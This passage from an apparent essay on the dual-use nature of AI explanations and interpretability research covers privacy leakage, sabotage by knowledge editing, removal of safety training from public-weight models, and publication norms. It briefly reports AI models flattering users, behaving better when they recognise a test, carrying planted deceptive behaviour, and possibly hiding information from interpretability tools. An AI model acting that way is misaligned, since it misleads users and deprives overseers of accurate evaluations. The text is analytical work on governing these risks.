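Noise has a similar effect. Suppose the bank adds Laplace noise, a standard choice for differential privacy, that shifts each SHAP value by 1.5 on average. The true value of −2 for the district will then appear as zero or higher for about one applicant in eight. A bank that forges its explanations can blame the noise, and an applicant who asks twice will get two different answers even from an honest bank. The bank could in principle use the same kind of cryptography that ExpProof uses for LIME's random copies to prove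 that it drew the noise fairly, but the applicant's explanation might still be wrong.

The conflict is much less severe for training data. An auditor needs to know how the model treats people, but rarely whose records it learned from. A developer can reduce leakage of those records by preventing the model from memorising them, which generally also helps its accuracy on new cases. If the model has memorised people's records, though, a faithful explanation may have to reflect that. Shokri and colleagues suspect that LIME and SmoothGrad resisted their attack because both methods test the model on unrealistic inputs, and they regard the lack of leakage as a possible flaw in the explanations. A provider that chooses a method for its low leakage may therefore get explanations that reveal little about the model.

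### Whether access rules would solve the problem

One could argue that bad access policies are to blame for all of this, rather than explanations. A bank that lets strangers send unlimited queries and receive gradients could instead give each applicant a single explanation of the decision on her application.

The objection holds for the most efficient attacks, nearly all of which assume that the attacker can choose his queries. An applicant who receives one counterfactual about herself can't use it to copy a neural network. Shokri and colleagues' attack also requires an explanation of the record the attacker wants to learn about, and a bank should give that explanation only to the person the record describes.

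However, access rules don't prevent every attack. Oksuz and colleagues found attacks that still work after a provider stops issuing explanations, because the attacker builds his own from the model's predictions. This partly supports the objection, since the leak then comes from the predictions. Other attacks use explanations that their rightful recipients have shared or lost. A provider that publishes a simple stand-in for its model can't control who studies the stand-in, and Naretto and colleagues found that such stand-ins can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original model does.

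It is hard to write a rule that separates attackers from legitimate recipients, because they may be the same people. When applicants rejected by a bank pool their explanations to expose discrimination, they are doing what a competitor would do to copy the bank's model. The bank can't tell the two apart by their queries, and it has an interest in treating both as attackers.

A better rule would give different recipients different amounts of detail. An auditor bound to secrecy could receive the model's parameters, while an applicant could get a proven answer to one question, such as whether the bank would have approved her at another address. European law already works somewhat like this when a company claims a trade secret, but the applicant then depends on an authority or a court to compare the explanation with the model.

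## Whether interpretability research helps defenders more than attackers

An attacker can also use an explanation to change the model itself. Gradients and counterfactuals rarely help with this, because they describe a model's behaviour but not which internal parts produce it. Internal interpretability tools are designed to find those parts, and someone who knows which part produces a behaviour can strengthen or weaken that behaviour.

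Knowledge editing changes a single fact stored in a language model's weights. A hospital could use it to correct a wrong dose in a medical chatbot, but a saboteur could also use it to replace a correct dose with a harmful one. Early methods damaged the model's general abilities, which might have revealed the sabotage. Newer methods largely avoid this damage, and Barez and colleagues warn that harmful edits are more likely to go unnoticed as editing becomes more precise.

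The same applies to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. People have already used findings about models' internals to weaken the safety training of models whose weights are public.

Public weights matter because outsiders need a copy of a model to edit it. Someone who uses a chatbot on the developer's servers can only send it text, and the developer can filter those requests or close the account. With downloaded weights, a user can leave out the filters, edit the model in private and share the result, and the developer can't recall the copies. But independent researchers need the weights too. The single-token attacks on sparse autoencoders, for instance, used models with public weights.

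### The case for a defender's advantage

Most of the public debate about the dangers of interpretability concerns its effect on AI capabilities, meaning what models can do, rather than sabotage. The debate takes place largely on online forums for AI safety researchers, many of whom fear that capabilities are advancing faster than alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. On this view, interpretability research does harm if it mainly helps companies build more powerful models.

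Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, argues that most interpretability research helps defenders more than attackers. He borrows the idea from biosecurity. A laboratory that makes a virus deadlier to develop a vaccine has certainly created a new threat, while the vaccine may fail. Better ventilation protects against many viruses and gives attackers almost no help. Hobbhahn thinks interpretability is usually more like ventilation.

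One of Hobbhahn's reasons is that defenders can act on a finding immediately. If a tool shows that a model is dangerous, its developer can switch the model off, whereas using the same information to build a stronger model takes further research. A commenter under Soares's post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) objects that a tool for debugging models helps with almost any work on them, including improving their capabilities. Hobbhahn's reason also fails for sabotage, because someone who wants to weaken a safeguard doesn't have to build a better model first.

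Hobbhahn adds that interpretability researchers can make progress without creating anything dangerous. They can develop their tools on small networks and inspect a large model during training, before anyone uses it. He concedes that this might not hold for a highly capable AI that tried to hide information. A commenter on his post expects such an AI to have learned about the tools online, including what its developers use them to look for. Barez and colleagues also think that sufficiently capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis. These are possibilities rather than observed cases.

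Hobbhahn also counts generality in favour of interpretability, because he expects general methods to favour defenders more clearly than a close study of one phenomenon would. For example, the study of circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out part of a computation, began with image networks and carried over to language models. A commenter under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a later forum post, would rather see researchers concentrate on models' values. He thinks alignment is harder than capabilities research and has fewer people working on it, so he expects exploratory studies to produce mostly capability gains. Another commenter replies that a targeted study can't help with problems nobody has thought of yet.

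Advising researchers to study only a model's values makes sense if the danger is faster AI progress, but it may make sabotage easier. Knowing how a model represents its values, or its reasons for refusing a request, is of little use for building a more powerful model, but it is what someone needs to weaken those values. Researchers therefore have to decide which danger worries them more before they can tell which topics are safe to study.

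Hobbhahn's last reason is that alignment needs interpretability more than capabilities research does. Engineers can improve a model by trial and error without knowing why a change works, but he doubts that anyone can be sure a model is aligned without understanding it in detail. But trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, and another commenter under Soares's post reports a suggestion that companies may then turn to interpretability for ideas. On alignment, Barez and colleagues ask whether anyone would still need to understand a model's mechanisms if other methods could guarantee its safety. They expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, but note that researchers disagree about the longer run.

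Hobbhahn names some exceptions. He thinks the advantage disappears when researchers understand a system well enough to improve it but not why the improvement works. His example is scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves with more data and computation. He also saw some chance that interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's analysis of "grokking" would eventually lead to better models. Grokking happens when a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to handle new ones correctly, long after it seemed to have stopped learning. Nanda replied that the work concerned toy models and was far from the state of the art. Hobbhahn still thought publishing it had been right.

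### Publishing, sharing privately or keeping findings closed

A year later, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) replaced the general verdict with a test for each result. Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal mechanisms. They would decide whether to publish a finding by comparing how easily it advances alignment with how much it could advance capabilities. A finding can advance capabilities directly, inspire other work that does, or speed up engineers' experiments.

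They recommend showing risky results to a few trusted people first. The researcher can then post on a specialist forum, release a preprint or submit to a conference, and each step reaches more readers who care about capabilities and not alignment. They consider methods for detecting something inside a model, such as probes, less risky than basic insights that could change how engineers design or train models. Publishing another example of a known kind of circuit carries very little risk.

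The test is hard to apply. Hobbhahn and Chan think a result's usefulness for capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If that were strictly true, the ratio would be the same for every result, and researchers using the test would publish everything or nothing. The test can only distinguish between results whose ratios differ, as those of probes may. Hobbhahn and Chan also expect a few findings to have most of the impact, good or bad, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

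Soares supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. He would restrict findings that could significantly advance capabilities to a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use them for that purpose. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not yet close to such findings and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected any success large enough to matter for safety to produce serious capability gains first. He also thought it much more important to stop publishing research that advances capabilities directly.

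One commenter replied to Soares that secrecy has bigger drawbacks than he assumes. A small group could keep a single great insight to themselves, but interpretability also produces software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. The commenter would rather everyone could look inside their models in five years' time, even if capabilities were six months further along as a result.

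Others think the danger is exaggerated. Hobbhahn and Chan collected opinions from several researchers, one of whom, who signed only as Richard, ranked publishing interpretability research far down the list of things to worry about. Nanda wrote that newcomers in particular worry about it far too much. He thinks choosing what to research matters more than deciding whether to publish, since most research that would do harm if published is probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques for making a network more interpretable also make it perform worse, which limits their appeal to companies.

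A contributor who signed as Lucius gave the best answer to this optimism. He agreed that interpretability research had hardly improved capabilities so far, but thought this was only because the research was still very bad. In his view, alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that performs about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019, and anyone who understood that much could probably build far better models too. If he is right, the field has been harmless because it has achieved so little, and researchers should agree on rules for secrecy before they need them.

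Barez and colleagues come closest to addressing sabotage. They call mechanistic interpretability "inherently dual-use" and say it strengthens both attackers and defenders. But they see no justification for restricting the research itself, because openness lets outsiders repeat studies and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. Work on explanations supports this argument. Outside researchers showed that a provider can fool LIME and make feature visualizations display the Mona Lisa, and auditors would be worse off if they didn't know this.

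Their position is less permissive than this suggests. They want researchers to leave out details about safety-critical behaviour when the potential harm warrants it, and to work with developers to fix a deployed model's flaws before publishing a detailed analysis of them. They also advise developers to combine several independent safeguards and test them against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work. In practice, their position is similar to Hobbhahn and Chan's, though they worry mainly about attacks on existing models and less about faster progress towards new ones.

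### What interpretability has contributed to stronger models

These arguments rest mostly on guesses about the future, but there is some evidence about the past. The case that alarmed the forums was "Hungry Hungry Hippos", or H3, a December 2022 paper that proposed a new design for language models. Most language models use attention, which compares every token in a text with the others, so a text ten times as long takes about 100 times as many comparisons. H3 belongs to a family called state space models, which instead update a running summary as they process the text. The computation for its main operation grows roughly in proportion to $N \log N$ for a text of $N$ tokens, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens takes only about 13 times as much computation.

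*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes the H3 researchers on what they drew from interpretability. They sketched a small attention model that can solve a task called associative recall, and described the sketch as "inspired by the construction" in a study of induction heads by the AI company Anthropic. In associative recall, a model reads pairs such as "a 2, b 7, c 4" and has to answer "7" when it sees "b" again. An induction head is a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, which is what the task requires. The study therefore helped explain something attention does well that a competing design would have to match. The researchers who developed Hyena, a successor to H3, wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without several things, including research on the mechanisms of language models.

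Such acknowledgements show influence, but not how much longer the work would have taken without it. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of only two capabilities papers with interpretability as a core motivation. One person who replied to the case study knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. That reply is now dated because Mamba, a later state space model, adapted part of H3's design, and companies have since combined Mamba layers with attention in large language models.

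Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a longer list of successes. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find the then-best image classifier on ImageNet, which contradicts the claim that interpretability had never improved a leading model. Potts also credits interpretability with better image models and better state space models, including H3. He even counts the close study that led to better ways of encoding word positions in language models. His list is longer than the forum's partly because he defines "interpretability" more broadly. He was also answering sceptics who considered the field useless, so he had a reason to stress its contributions to performance, just as the forum writers had a reason to look for harm.

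The spillover is therefore real, but there are few known examples, and they don't settle what would happen if researchers reached the depth of understanding that Lucius has in mind.

### What it has contributed to safety

There was also little evidence that interpretability had helped defenders when Potts wrote in August 2025. He thought gains in safety had come mostly from testing models' behaviour, adjusting their training and designing the surrounding software well. Earlier that year, OpenAI's GPT-4o had begun flattering users and agreeing with them far too much. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing its training and instructions. No internal tool gave a warning. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on extensive behavioural testing for now and treat interpretability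 as a long-term investment.

Anthropic used interpretability to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, and its answers alone can't rule this out. Anthropic therefore suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test, and reported in the system card published with the model that it then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This suggested that ordinary testing had made the model look somewhat safer than it was, which is useful for a developer to know before release. However, Anthropic was auditing its own model, and suppressing an internal signal can have unintended effects.

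Results from outside such audits are mixed. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a model's activations to detect planted deceptive behaviour that could escape standard behavioural tests. They also cite a 2026 study in which internal tools gave automated auditing programs no clear advantage over programs that only questioned the model. Auditors can learn things from internal tools that they can't learn from outputs, but nobody has yet shown that they generally do better with these tools.

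The records of how defenders and attackers have used interpretability aren't good enough to show whether it helps one side more as a whole. It makes more sense to ask which side a particular finding helps more.

### When publication helps the attacker

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) provide a way to judge whether research helps defenders more than attackers. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they have the skill to use it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many people would start working on a solution, whether one exists, and how easily it would reach everyone who needs it.

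Publication most helps people who have the skill to use a finding but not to make it themselves. A paper may therefore be enough for a capable team, which can write its own code, while a less capable team may need the code as well. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse, which researchers sometimes give, that publishing does no harm because somebody else would soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

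The table applies their questions to two kinds of finding: an attack on saliency maps, such as the retrained networks whose maps display the number 42, and a discovery about how safety training works inside a language model.

| Question | Attack on saliency maps | Finding about safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Who could misuse it? | Providers and their suppliers | Anyone with a copy of the weights |
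| Would they have found it anyway? | Large providers might have | Some would, and they have other methods |
| How much skill do they need? | Enough to retrain a network | Little, once someone shares an altered model |
| Would defenders have found it anyway? | Few auditors would | Large developers might have |
| Does a solution exist? | Several partial ones | Partial ones, mostly for future models |
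| Can it reach everyone who needs it? | Yes, auditors can change their methods | Only on the developer's own servers |

Publishing the attack on saliency maps looks clearly beneficial. A large bank with a research department could have devised the attack on its own, but the average auditor would have kept trusting the maps. An auditor who knows about the attack can test whether the highlighted pixels matter or query the model directly, and neither check requires the bank to repair its model. Publishing the attack code is harder to judge, because it could let a small lender's only programmer do what he couldn't have worked out alone. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing a way to detect the attack alongside the code.

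Shevlane and Dafoe warn, however, that attackers can often train a system to evade a detector, and they see this as a reason not to make every detector freely available. Companies can evade the fairwashing detector in much the same way.

The finding about safety training is harder to judge. It helps attackers less than one might expect, because they already have other ways to get around a model's refusals. Barez and colleagues report that safety training is so fragile that further training on an unrelated task can accidentally undo some of it. But one skilled person can alter a model and share it with thousands of people who could not have altered it themselves.

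Defenders benefit as well, because the finding may show that a model has learned to refuse dangerous requests but still has the knowledge needed to answer them. A developer can respond by removing dangerous material from the training data. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on filtered data, still resisted misuse after further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. However, a model may still be able to look up the missing information, and filtering comes too late for models that are already public.

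### Flaws that nobody can patch

Computer security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the software's maker, give it time to prepare a patch to fix it, and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this works well for software because a company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers install it automatically. They add that attackers would probably have found the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

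AI researchers have borrowed ideas about disclosure from software security. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake text, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Other teams used arguments from software security to defend publishing similar models immediately. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison holds, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch.

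Their argument concerns people who use AI against society, so it doesn't directly cover flaws in the models themselves. Whether publishing those flaws helps defenders more than attackers depends on where the model runs. A developer can change a model on its own servers for all users at once, much as a website's owner can update a site. In that case, it makes sense to wait for the developer before publishing, as Barez and colleagues recommend.

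Released weights are more like the locks in another of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant replacing the locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing such findings was normal in his own field.

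In software, researchers who find a flaw delay publishing it until a patch is ready. If a model's weights are already public, waiting a year to publish protects people no better than waiting a month, because the existing copies will still be just as vulnerable. The developer can release a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. A delay only helps developers who have not yet released their models.

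If researchers keep quiet about how easily others can weaken safety training, developers and regulators will overestimate how well it protects a model after release. Researchers can easily warn them without publishing a working method, and there is a strong case for doing so even when publishing the method would be hard to justify. A developer who knows that the safeguard can be removed, and roughly why, can judge a new model by what it could do without its safety training. If that would be too dangerous, she can keep the weights on her own servers, where she can still repair the model.
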